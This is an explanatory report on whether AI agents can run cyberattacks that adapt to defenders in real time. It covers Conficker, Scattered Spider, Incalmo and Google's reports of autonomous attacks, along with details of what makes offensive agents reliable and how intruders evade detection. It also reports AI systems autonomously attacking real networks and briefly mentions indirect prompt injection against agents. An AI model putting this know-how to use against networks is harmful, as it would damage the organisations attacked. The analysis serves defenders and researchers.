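# Cyberattacks that adapt to defences in real time, and whether AI systems can carry them out today

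## What it means for an attack to adapt while it is happening

Real-time adaptation in a cyberattack means changing the attack while it is under way in response to something the defender has just done. Skilled human intruders do this when they lose a stolen account and switch to another, or when they read the victim's email to find out whether anyone has noticed them. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. Whether such an agent can adapt when a defender fights back, with no person directing or rescuing it, is a newer question.

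Security writers use the word "adaptive" loosely. They apply it to worms, disguised malware and attacks on AI models, and in several of these uses neither the attacker nor the software is reacting to anything.

### The course of an intrusion

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a cyberattack as a chain of stages. The attacker does reconnaissance, chooses a target, exploits a flaw in its software, and eventually carries out an objective such as stealing data or destroying systems. There is usually a long stretch between entry and objective, during which attackers have to keep their access, obtain more powerful accounts, and move from the first machine to the ones they need to reach.

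Scattered Spider, a criminal group that extorts large companies, shows the stages in practice. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that agencies in four countries signed and updated in July 2025, describes how members pose as employees by phone until a help desk resets a password. Because they get in by persuading an employee, there is no software flaw to repair. They then install remote-access software so they can return, search the network for backups, source code and stored credentials, and copy data out. Sometimes they also encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

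Every stage leaves traces that a defender can find, and every stage depends on something that a defender can take away.

### Detecting, containing and patching

Detection means discovering an intruder. Defenders read activity logs, run software that raises an alarm at unusual behaviour, and plant honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to reveal intruders who touch them. Detection alone does not hinder the attacker, though an attacker who learns of it may behave differently.

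In containment, the defender tries to cut off the intruder by isolating machines, closing accounts, or revoking passwords and keys. The defender may also try to disrupt the control channel, the connection through which attackers send instructions to machines they have taken over. Containment can be quick, but it is often partial. For example, an intruder who loses one of three stolen accounts can still use the other two.

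A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. A flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix is called a zero-day, and defenders must rely on containment until a patch is available. Patching stops attackers from getting in through the flaw, but it doesn't remove those already inside, and it protects only the machines whose owners install the update.

An active defender is a person or program that watches the network and takes such steps during the attack. Many protections are static, such as a firewall with fixed rules, which blocks the same things throughout an attack. Getting past a static defence may take great skill, but it doesn't show whether the attacker can adapt when the defence changes.

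### The attacker's loop

For the attacker, adaptation is a loop of noticing that something has changed, working out why, choosing another course, and acting on it before the defender's next move.

An intruder can often tell that something has gone wrong, because a connection drops or a password stops working, but it is harder to work out why. A password that worked an hour ago may fail because the defender closed the account, because its owner changed the password on schedule, or because a server is down. An intruder who guesses wrong may keep trying a closed account and set off more alarms, or may abandon a good route because of a temporary fault. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that losing track of the state of an operation is a weakness of AI systems. This weakness would cause many of its problems when a system has to work out why something failed.

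How quickly an attacker must act depends on the defender. Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a case in which the attackers had little time. Russian government hackers had broken into an unclassified government network and, when its defenders found them, stayed instead of fleeing as such intruders normally did. "It was basically hand-to-hand combat within a network," Ledgett said, as quoted in Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). Each time the defenders removed the intruders' control channel, the intruders brought in a new one. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) identified the network as the State Department's, reported that the battle lasted 24 hours, and corrected its date from 2015 to 2014 after checking with the NSA. The human attackers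 therefore repeated the loop several times within about a day.

Scattered Spider eavesdrops on defenders, which leaves it much less to infer about their response. Its members often search a victim's chat and email for talk of the intrusion, and they frequently join the calls on which staff discuss how to respond. The FBI and its partners think they probably do so to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in.

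### Four levels of adaptation

These cases differ in what the attacker reacted to, and the evidence on AI systems differs in the same way. Four levels separate the possibilities:

1. **Trying again differently after a failure.** One attempt does not work, and the next one is not a plain repeat of it.
2. **Taking another route after containment.** The defender removes a machine, an account or a control channel, and the attacker carries on by other means.
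3. **Changing conduct because of a belief about what the defender can see.** The attacker goes quiet, for instance, after reading a message in which staff discuss an alarm.
4. **Replanning after a patch closes the way in.** The attacker has to find a different flaw, or a route that needs no flaw at all.

This scale was created for this report to sort evidence, and it doesn't correspond to any standard in security research. The numbers don't measure difficulty. An intruder with a spare account can reach level 2 with little thought, while level 4 may require a discovery.

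Level 1 alone is not real-time adaptation, because an attempt can fail against a static defence or through the attacker's own mistake while no defender is active. Level 3 counts only when the attacker is responding to what defenders are doing at the time. An intruder who goes quiet after reading the staff's messages is doing so, but one who avoids a suspected honeypot is guessing at a trap set beforehand. Levels 2 and 4 always require a defender to act, but a change that follows the defender's action may have been planned all along. Showing that an attacker adapted therefore requires knowing what the defender did, when, and whether the attacker would have done the same thing anyway.

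By this standard the State Department intruders worked at level 2, and Scattered Spider's eavesdropping is the groundwork for level 3.

### Conficker: who did the adapting

It also matters whether a person or a program carries out the loop. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and from November 2008 it infected millions of Windows machines. Accounts of it describe many moves and counter-moves, so a casual reader could easily mistake the worm for an adaptive program.

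Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Conficker exploited on 23 October 2008. Attack tools for the flaw had existed since mid-September, according to research cited in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, so the flaw had been a zero-day for some weeks. Conficker appeared on 21 November, four weeks after the patch. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

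To receive new code from the worm's authors, each infected machine computed a daily list of internet domain names, using a rule built into the worm, and tried to contact them. The authors could run the same rule, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect. Defenders extracted the rule, worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the names before the authors could use them. When Microsoft publicly announced the coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group, on 12 February 2009, its members had already registered every name for the next ten days.

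The authors' successive versions looked like this:

| Version | First detected | Time since previous version | How infected machines looked for new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | – | 250 names a day, across 5 top-level domains (endings such as .com) |
| B | 29 December 2008 | about 5 weeks | 250 names a day, across 8 top-level domains |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 7 weeks | added a way to update without contacting a listed domain |
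| C | 4 March 2009 | about 2 weeks | 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, of which each machine tried 500; added direct exchange between infected machines |
| E | 7 April 2009 | about 5 weeks | direct exchange between infected machines |

Sources differ by a few days on some of these dates and label the versions differently. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) calls version C "version D", but gives the same discovery date and the same jump to 50,000 names, which took effect on 1 April.

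Version B++ appeared four days after the coalition's announcement, and version C less than three weeks after it. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, of the non-profit research institute SRI International, analysed version C within days. In *Conficker C Analysis* (2009), they concluded that the worm's authors were following the efforts to eliminate it, and that the new list of domain names "may represent a direct retort" to the blocking. The Rendon Group stated more firmly that the author was adapting to the coalition's methods. Some of the coalition's own members suspected instead that the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust the defenders, and that the real threat was the direct exchange between infected machines, which needed no domain names. Nobody had publicly identified the worm's authors at the time, so all these interpretations of their intentions are based on the code and the timing of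 its releases.

The change made containment much harder work. The defenders now needed the cooperation of registries in over 100 countries, some of which would not block a name without a court order, even though the list of names changed every day. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, written for ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, concluded that blocking names this way "does not scale". The defenders had to control every name, because the attackers needed only one. On 10 and 17 March the coalition failed to register two names that it should have taken, and more machines upgraded to version C.

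People did all of this adapting. The worm's lists came from a fixed rule, so the defenders could compute them ten days ahead. When the names stopped working, the infected machines computed the next day's list and tried again, without looking for the reason or changing the rule. The new behaviour came from new code that people had written. Porras and colleagues estimated that version C left as little as 15% of version B untouched. Infected machines also ran an update only if it carried the worm authors' digital signature.

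According to figures in the Rendon Group's study, between five and thirteen million computers still carried version A or B of the worm a year after its release. Those copies had been cut off from the worm's authors for months and had not established another connection to them.

The worm's creators reached level 2 on the four-level scale, adapting over weeks. The worm's own retries are at most a mechanical form of level 1. Version B has a feature that resembles level 4, since it could also spread through USB drives and weak passwords and so reached computers that the original flaw would not have exposed. But the patch for that flaw was older than the worm, and the Rendon Group did not link the new methods to the patch.

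An AI agent that did the authors' part of this work, without them, would be doing something new.

### What real-time adaptation is not

The oldest source of confusion about adaptive attacks is malware that changes its appearance without responding to defenders. Antivirus programs recognise many malicious files by their contents, so attackers produce variants that look different but do the same thing. In 2006, by one estimate, a program on the servers behind the Stration worm produced a new variant as often as every 30 minutes, whether or not defenders had noticed the previous one.

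Bengio and colleagues mention experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it is running and has the service generate code that antivirus software will miss. A language model can write code that no fixed rule would have produced. But if the malware makes the same call on every machine, regardless of what anyone there has done, it is better disguised but is not adapting to defenders. Relying on an AI service also makes the malware easier to contain, because the company that runs the service can suspend the attacker's account.

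People also mistake speed for adaptation. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to break into the monitoring system at SRI. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000 an hour, according to a *New Scientist* report that the Rendon Group quotes. No human team could have worked at that rate, but the program was doing the same thing every time. Speed does matter to the last step of the loop, since a quick attacker may finish before the defender acts, but an attack that ends that early gives no evidence of how the attacker would have handled a response.

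Machine-learning researchers use "adaptive attack" to mean an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it has to beat. The target is usually an AI model. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to AI agents, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will later read. This is a serious finding about the defences, but the attacker adapts while designing the attack, and the defence stays the same. Even if such an attack succeeded every time, it would not show whether the attacker can cope with a defender who changes the defence during the attack.

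In the same survey, Chhabra and colleagues also use the word in the other sense. They write that researchers have simulated fully autonomous attacks by several AI agents "capable of intelligently adapting to network defenses". This could describe anything from level 1 to level 4, because they do not say whether the defences in the simulation did anything while the attack was running.

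## The view that autonomous operation is the missing piece

One view is that AI systems already have many of the skills an intruder needs but cannot yet operate autonomously, meaning they cannot carry a long attack through many steps without a person directing or rescuing them. If this view is right, people will do most of the adapting in AI-assisted attacks until AI systems can operate autonomously.

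The best support for this view comes from the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio et al.), which examines how much of an attack AI can automate. The report does not examine how an AI attacker responds to a defender, so the argument about adaptation extends its findings.

### Two claims about bottlenecks

Bengio and colleagues write that fully automated attacks would "remove the bottleneck of human involvement" and could let attackers operate at much greater scale. This claim is about the number of attacks. When each intrusion needs a person, a group can run only as many at once as its members can follow.

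They also argue that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long attacks with many stages, so people still set the strategy, break the operation into manageable pieces and step in when the system makes a mistake. This unreliability is a bottleneck too, but it limits how far a single attack can get without help.

Either claim could be true without the other. A gang with perfectly reliable agents might still want a member to approve every ransom demand, and that member's time would limit the number of victims. A government with thousands of trained operators would have enough people, but its agents might still lose track of the task halfway through an intrusion.

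Evidence in early 2026 suggested that AI systems had strong technical skills but were weak at sustaining long tasks. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In programming, agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour, whereas an intrusion may last for days. In November 2025 an AI developer reported an intrusion in which its models did 80–90% of the work and people intervened only at critical decisions.

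Bengio and colleagues also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. This was weak evidence that AI systems could not carry one out. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them, so an autonomous attack could have gone unrecognised. Bengio and colleagues' own summary makes the stronger claim that AI systems cannot carry out such an attack, as does the headline of TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That claim rests mainly on laboratory studies.

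### Why adaptation depends on reliability

When a stolen password stops working, any attacker has to work out whether a defender is responsible, but an agent that makes mistakes has more explanations to consider. It may have mistyped the password, tried it on the wrong machine, made it up or locked the account itself. A failed attack can lock accounts or crash servers, as Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a review of AI systems that carry out authorised attacks to find weaknesses. To tell a defender's action from its own mistake, an agent needs an accurate record of what it has done, which can rule out many of these explanations.

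Frequent mistakes also make it harder for an agent to tell whether a defender caused a failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of an agent's steps fail because of a defender and 5% fail because of its own mistakes. The agent then causes five in six failures, so if it took every failure as a sign of detection, it would usually be wrong. If it cut its own mistakes to 0.5%, the defender would cause two in three failures, and the same inference would usually be right.

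Some kinds of adaptation need this understanding more than others. Level 2 on the four-level scale needs it least, since an agent with spare accounts can switch whenever one stops working. At level 3, going quiet in response to an alarm helps only if the agent is right about what defenders can see. At level 4, an agent whose attempt failed because it was clumsy may wrongly conclude that the flaw has been patched, and it will then give up a route that still works.

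Happe and Cito are more optimistic about how language models handle a changing network. A rule-based attack program keeps acting on outdated information unless its programmers gave it a way to discard that information. Happe and Cito speculate that language models perform well because they can ignore information that no longer fits. This speculation covers changes of any kind, including those the attacker has caused.

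### The failures behind the claim

Bengio and colleagues list three failures that keep AI systems from operating alone: they execute irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation, and fail to recover from simple errors without human help. Their sources for these are Happe and Cito's review, two experimental studies, and Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models.

The clearest evidence that language models issue irrelevant commands during attacks comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, in which an attacker had to steal data or take control of important machines. They tested existing attack systems on ten of the networks and compared the logs with solutions they had prepared. The best of these systems gave a language model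 an expert-written prompt and access to a command line. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of its commands were irrelevant to the solution, and it carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Another system repeatedly deleted the command history on the attacker's own machine, which did not help the attack.

These percentages may overstate the problem, because an intruder who doesn't know the solution has to explore, and human intruders also try approaches that fail. But each wasted command gives an active defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

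Losing earlier context was the most common cause of failure in the older experiment. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested three chatbots on 13 practice targets, with a human expert typing in exactly what the chatbot recommended. Over 195 trials, lost context came up 74 times as a cause of failure, false commands 55 times and deadlock 45 times. The chatbots also focused on their most recent work, pursuing one service in depth and forgetting what they had found elsewhere. This would be a serious handicap after defenders contain an attack, when the attacker needs to remember another way in.

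According to Happe and Cito, the typical limit on how much text a language model could hold at once rose from 4,000–16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2023 to 64,000–128,000 in 2024. The increase did not solve the problem of limited memory, because the models filled the extra space with clutter. In one run by Singer and colleagues, a model accumulated 54,000 tokens over 108 commands, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. The researchers think such long histories make it hard for the model to keep to a plan. In May 2026, *APT-Agent*, a paper on a new attack system, said that many existing systems still lost earlier context and repeated actions that had already failed.

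Keeping notes outside the model helps to some extent. Deng and colleagues built a tool, also called PentestGPT, that records what it has tried and found in a branching list of tasks. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of newer attack agents, attributes the tool's advantage over plain chatbots to this list, but reports that the tool still lost context and invented commands in long sessions. In Singer and colleagues' larger networks, it stopped after six commands at most.

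The evidence that AI systems cannot recover from simple errors is more mixed. Happe and Cito instead emphasise inconsistency, as the same system attacking the same network finds different routes on different runs. They also describe an earlier experiment by Happe and others on a realistic corporate network, in which models repaired some of their own errors. Anthropic reported in *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach instead of persisting with one that had failed. By mid-2025, then, some systems were reaching level 1, which means trying a different approach after a failure.

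Inconsistency matters more inside a defended network than it does in research. Happe and Cito mention that the researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the code of Linux, a widely used operating system. The model correctly identified a previously unknown flaw in eight of those runs. That is a good result for someone searching code in private, because the other 92 runs cost only money. But Happe and Cito warn that repeated runs inside someone else's network may trigger detection.

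### A reliable attacker that ignores defenders

The strongest evidence that unreliability can be fixed comes from the same study that documented so many failures. Singer and colleagues built a system, Incalmo, in which the language model decides only what to do next, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Conventional programs carry out the task, and a database records what the attacker has learned and which machines it controls. When both systems used Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important target in 37 of the 40 networks, and the best earlier system did so in three. Successful attacks took 12–54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks with Incalmo.

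*APT-Agent* describes a similar remedy. Its system checks the model's commands against a database of valid ones before running them, and completed 84% of its attacks from start to finish.

These results partly support the view, since agents got much further once they stopped losing track of their work. They also suggest that the missing piece could be ordinary software around the model, which attackers could build without waiting for a better model.

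However, Singer and colleagues left defenders out of the design, as earlier researchers had. Incalmo updates its database from the results of its own tasks. If a defender disconnected a captured machine, the database would presumably list it as available until a task there failed. The agent would then still have to work out why the task had failed. An agent that operates autonomously in a network where nobody responds may still lack the means to recognise a defender. Autonomy may be necessary for AI systems to adapt on their own, but these experiments do not show that it is sufficient.

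### Where AI makes attacks cheaper

AI can help attackers a great deal before it can run a whole operation. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk is AI making stages of an attack that used to require much time or expertise far quicker and easier. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months.

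To find the phases that take the most resources, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, assuming that a specialist of median skill at Google did the work without AI. The researchers called any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources a bottleneck.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
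|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious software and other tools | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the malicious software to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |

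More than half of the cost comes from weaponisation and reconnaissance, which an attacker can largely complete before a defender has anything to respond to. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, the same budget would pay for roughly twice as many attacks, but the attacker would be no better at handling a defender. The estimates are also a poor guide to the cost of replanning, because the experts priced attacks whose course they already knew.

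Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 challenges, and its strengths did not neatly match the phases of an attack that take the most resources. It solved 11 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, compared with 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting flaws. The researchers suggest that it did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other challenges, the model often made small syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck repeating minor variations of the same approach.

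Some of the operational security challenges also tested adaptation, but the researchers report no separate score for them, so the 40% does not show how well the model could adapt. They concluded overall that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them do more. This supports the claim about the number of attacks but does not show whether an agent can carry out a single long one.

### The arithmetic of a long attack

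Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. Testers have evaluated AI systems on a simulated attack with 32 steps. If every step must succeed and the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes an attack of that length with probability *p*³².

| Assumption | Chance per step | Chance over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
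| The agent succeeds 95% of the time | 95% | 19% |
| The agent succeeds 98% of the time | 98% | 52% |
| The agent succeeds 95% of the time and repairs 80% of its failures | 99% | 72% |
| Defenders have a 3% chance of noticing each step | 97% unnoticed | 38% unnoticed |
| The agent repairs its failures and also has to stay unnoticed | 96% | 27% |

Repair makes such a large difference because an agent that fails at 5% of its steps and fixes four in five of those failures is left with a failure rate of 1%. An inability to recover from simple errors would therefore matter a lot, and progress on it could quickly change what agents can do.

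Detection then removes much of the gain. The agent has a 38% chance of getting through 32 steps unnoticed, and about a 27% chance of both completing them and going unnoticed.

The independence assumption leaves out several things, most importantly that a defender who has noticed something makes every later step harder. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, but the defender notices it after step 16 and closes accounts and isolates machines until its chance at each remaining step is only 90%. Its overall chance of finishing falls from 72% to about 16%. An agent that adapts well would lose less, so a test of adaptation should measure the agent's success rate after detection. But a defender who notices only at step 31 may be too late to stop the attack.

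Repairs can also get the agent detected. If every failure leads to ten more attempts, each with the same 3% chance of detection, the chance of staying undetected drops from 38% to about 25%.

Errors in real attacks tend to be connected. Singer and colleagues observed that an agent that gets one exploit wrong fails to capture that machine and also never discovers the weaknesses behind it. Connected errors can also make retrying less useful. If the steps were independent, an agent with a 19% chance of finishing would succeed at least once in five full attempts about 66% of the time. But an agent that cannot do one of the required steps at all will fail all five.

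The simple model can also underestimate an agent's chance of success, since a real network may have several routes to the same target. An agent that can switch between them does not need every step to succeed.

### One person steering many agents

Attackers may not need full autonomy. If agents do 80–90% of the work, and this saves a person 80–90% of the time an intrusion takes, that person could run five to ten times as many intrusions. That would be enough for many criminal groups, even though each attack would still need a person.

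Human involvement also does not prove that the agents are unreliable. In the 2025 intrusion described by Bengio and colleagues, people intervened at critical decision points. They may have stepped in because the system would otherwise have failed, or because they wanted to make the final decision on actions that it could have taken alone.

Under this arrangement, though, an agent that needs help responding to an active defender can adapt only as fast as the person can react. Suppose each agent needs one decision an hour and the person takes five minutes over each. One person can then serve at most twelve agents, and only if their requests arrive evenly spaced. If a security company warns all twelve victims at once and they all begin containment, the last agent will wait 55 minutes before anyone looks at its problem, and if this happens at night, it may wait until morning.

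Whether that delay matters depends on the defender. The Russian intruders in the State Department network kept up with its defenders for 24 hours, and Conficker's developers took weeks between versions and still kept control of many machines. Human attackers can adapt fast enough against human defenders, at least when they focus on one victim, but they are too slow when a defender isolates machines within minutes or many victims respond together. An attacker could avoid the delay by letting the agents choose their own responses, but the agents would then need the reliability that human supervision was meant to replace.

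## Two rival views: that the capability has arrived, and that it is overstated

Two other views compete with the idea that AI systems lack only the ability to operate autonomously. Some people think AI systems already operate autonomously and that the ability to adapt has come with that autonomy. Others think security companies and the press have exaggerated or misdescribed the threat.

### The view that autonomous attacks have arrived

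Google has made the bluntest claim that the capability has arrived. In November 2026 it published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI. "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived," the company said in a statement quoted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026).

Google's main evidence was a system that watches for software updates, works out which flaw each one fixes, and attacks computers that have not yet installed it. Google's analysts believe it carried out the first attack run by AI from start to finish, with no human deciding or approving any step (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Two months earlier, the same analysts had seen no fully autonomous system used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches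 into exploits*).

The analysts also put the threat at "Stage 5" on their own scale. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, describes this stage as AI models carrying out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This description and "no human in the loop" can both be true if the operator sets the system up, perhaps choosing the targets, and then leaves it to get past obstacles without help.

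The broader argument for this view is about a year older. In October 2025, security specialists Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, that AI agents can link the parts of an attack together and hack on their own, "at computer speeds and scale".

Adkins, Evron and Schneier take most of their examples from the summer of 2025. The company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards, after its AI found more than 1,000 flaws in a few months. Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered Russian malware that, while running, had a language model write commands for surveying the machine and stealing data. Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into networks, pick out data to steal and decide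 how much money to demand. The three writers describe how much of the work AI did in these cases, but they don't describe a defender intervening in any of them, so the examples support the claim about autonomy better than any claim about adaptation.

They think AI agents can be dangerous without outdoing the best human hackers, because excelling in speed, scale, scope or sophistication is enough. They expect agents to excel at all four eventually, though the most skilled people probably keep an edge for now. But Conficker showed that speed and scale alone do not amount to adaptation.

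One of their predictions does concern adaptation, namely that attackers could look for new flaws during an operation instead of months in advance. If a patch closed the flaw an agent was using, an agent with this ability could search the victim's other software for another flaw and continue the attack. This is level 4 on the four-level scale.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier expect defenders to benefit as well. They imagine organisations using AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for the vendor. Attacking agents would then be searching for flaws while defending agents removed them. They call all of this speculation and say that AI attacks may not develop in the ways they fear.

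### From "runs without a person" to "responds to defenders"

In November 2025, Google described malware that uses a language model while running as a step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware", though it called the malware "still nascent". Some of it disguised its own code to escape detection. That alone is not real-time adaptation, though people often treat the two abilities as one.

The reasoning that leads from autonomy to adaptation goes roughly like this:

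1. An AI agent carries an attack from start to finish with no person helping.
2. Real attacks run into obstacles, so the agent must have got past them on its own.
3. A defender's response is an obstacle.
4. The agent can therefore get past a defender's response.

The conclusion would follow only if the agent had met defenders who responded, and an agent can finish an attack without meeting any.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom in 2017, before the age of language models, was fully autonomous but could not adapt. It spread from network to network with nobody directing it. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay of September 2026, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins writes that the worm reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because he had activated its kill switch, a built-in way of turning the ransomware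 off. WannaCry could not find a way round this, and copies of it still spread today without holding anyone's files to ransom.

A supporter of the inference could answer that WannaCry did only what its programmers had written, whereas a language model can produce an action that nobody prepared. This difference makes autonomy better evidence of adaptation in an AI agent than in a worm. Long attacks usually include failures, so an agent that completes several of them alone can probably diagnose some failures and try something else. According to CyberInsider, Google's report of September 2026 described agents that scan targets and troubleshoot failures by themselves, which is level 1.

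A faulty command often produces an error message that explains the problem, whereas a defender doesn't explain why an attempt failed, and the agent's next attempt may provoke a stronger response. An agent can become very good at fixing its own errors without being able to handle either difficulty.

Attackers who aim at many victims have little need to adapt. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system tries one flaw on 10,000 websites, that 5% of them lack the patch, and that defenders stop the attack at half of those. The system still breaks into 250 websites without adapting. The system that Google described works in a similar way. It does react to defenders, but a new patch starts its attack instead of interrupting it. To reach level 4, the system would have to find another way into computers that had the update installed.

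These systems are noisy, which is further evidence against the inference. Otto reports that Google's analysts described tools that give up stealth for speed, and Riley adds that the trail they leave makes them easier to detect. An agent at level 3, which changes its behaviour in response to what defenders can see, would presumably be quieter. However, noise matters little to an attacker if the attack is over before anyone reacts.

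The security company Sophos had a similar experience. Its *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes an AI agent's attack as loud and says that existing detections caught it. Sophos also found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways past detection software. Such tests may make a later attack harder to spot, but the adapting happens before the attack starts.

### The view that the threat is overstated

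Hutchins wrote his essay to dispute the claim that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. The phrase has remained popular. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published eight weeks after the essay, gives advice on defending against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use AI frameworks.

Hutchins first argues that fast, automated attacks are not new. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. He writes that the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

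This is true of the parts of an attack that ordinary programs already handle. But Hutchins himself explains that in a typical ransomware attack, after an automated break-in, people do most of the work of obtaining powerful accounts and moving between machines. A language model would compete with those people. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess a text as long as his essay. He uses this figure to show that AI defenders are slow, but an attacking agent working at that pace would still be faster than many human intruders.

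He replies that the routes from a first foothold to control of a whole network vary so little that a simple script could follow them, and that criminals have not bothered to write one because they already succeed without it. This argument is strong for networks whose defenders respond slowly or not at all. It is weaker where defenders respond quickly, because a script fails once they close the routes its programmer foresaw. A language model might find another route, so any advantage AI has over ordinary code inside a network should appear in these better-defended networks.

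Hutchins also says that most criminals have not adopted generative AI. They buy ready-made services instead, including malware and access to company networks, which he considers cheaper and more effective than anything they could build with AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, says that all attackers can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". The two disagree less than they seem to, because Hultquist's claim covers even a criminal who has a chatbot write an email, while Hutchins is talking about attacks that AI automates, which he calls extremely rare.

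Google's November report is newer than Hutchins's essay, and so is *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools. Such attacks clearly happen outside laboratories, though these reports do not establish how common they are. Hutchins never ruled them out, and he promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks began.

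Google and Hutchins nearly agree about attackers' methods. In the statement quoted by Matthews, Hultquist says attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. Hutchins likewise expects faster versions of existing attacks. They differ over the remedy. Hultquist wants defenders to use AI agents too, according to Mancini. Hutchins wants them to put stored passwords out of attackers' reach, limit which machines can connect to each other, and let ordinary software isolate a machine and lock its user's account as soon as there is a clear alarm. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that other experts also think established security measures can largely control the threat. These measures should hinder an attacker who adapts, since they leave fewer alternative routes, but this does not show whether AI could find the routes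 that remain.

One disputed piece of evidence is breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to get from the first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The security company CrowdStrike put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Hutchins points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. CrowdStrike also reported an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but Hutchins sees little evidence in this that AI made the attackers faster.

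*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts his conclusions but objects to his reasoning. It argues that he should not call one figure solid and reject the other, since both come from the same data and the same press release. The objection is fair about the 29-minute figure, because CrowdStrike's cases may not be typical. His point about causes still holds, because an increase in the number of attackers who use AI would not show that AI sped them up, even if the count were accurate. The long trend does not show whether AI played a part either, since AI could have taken over from earlier causes after 2022. Breakout time is also weak evidence of adaptation, as many attackers break out before any defender has acted.

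Hutchins's account of defenders is more relevant. He thinks the most common failure is that software detects the intruder and raises an alarm, but the organisation reacts too slowly. Staff may wipe the machine that set off the alarm while the stolen passwords still work elsewhere, and full containment can take days. If he is right, attackers seldom face a response quick and complete enough to force a change of plan. AI agents could then succeed in many real attacks without anyone learning whether they can adapt.

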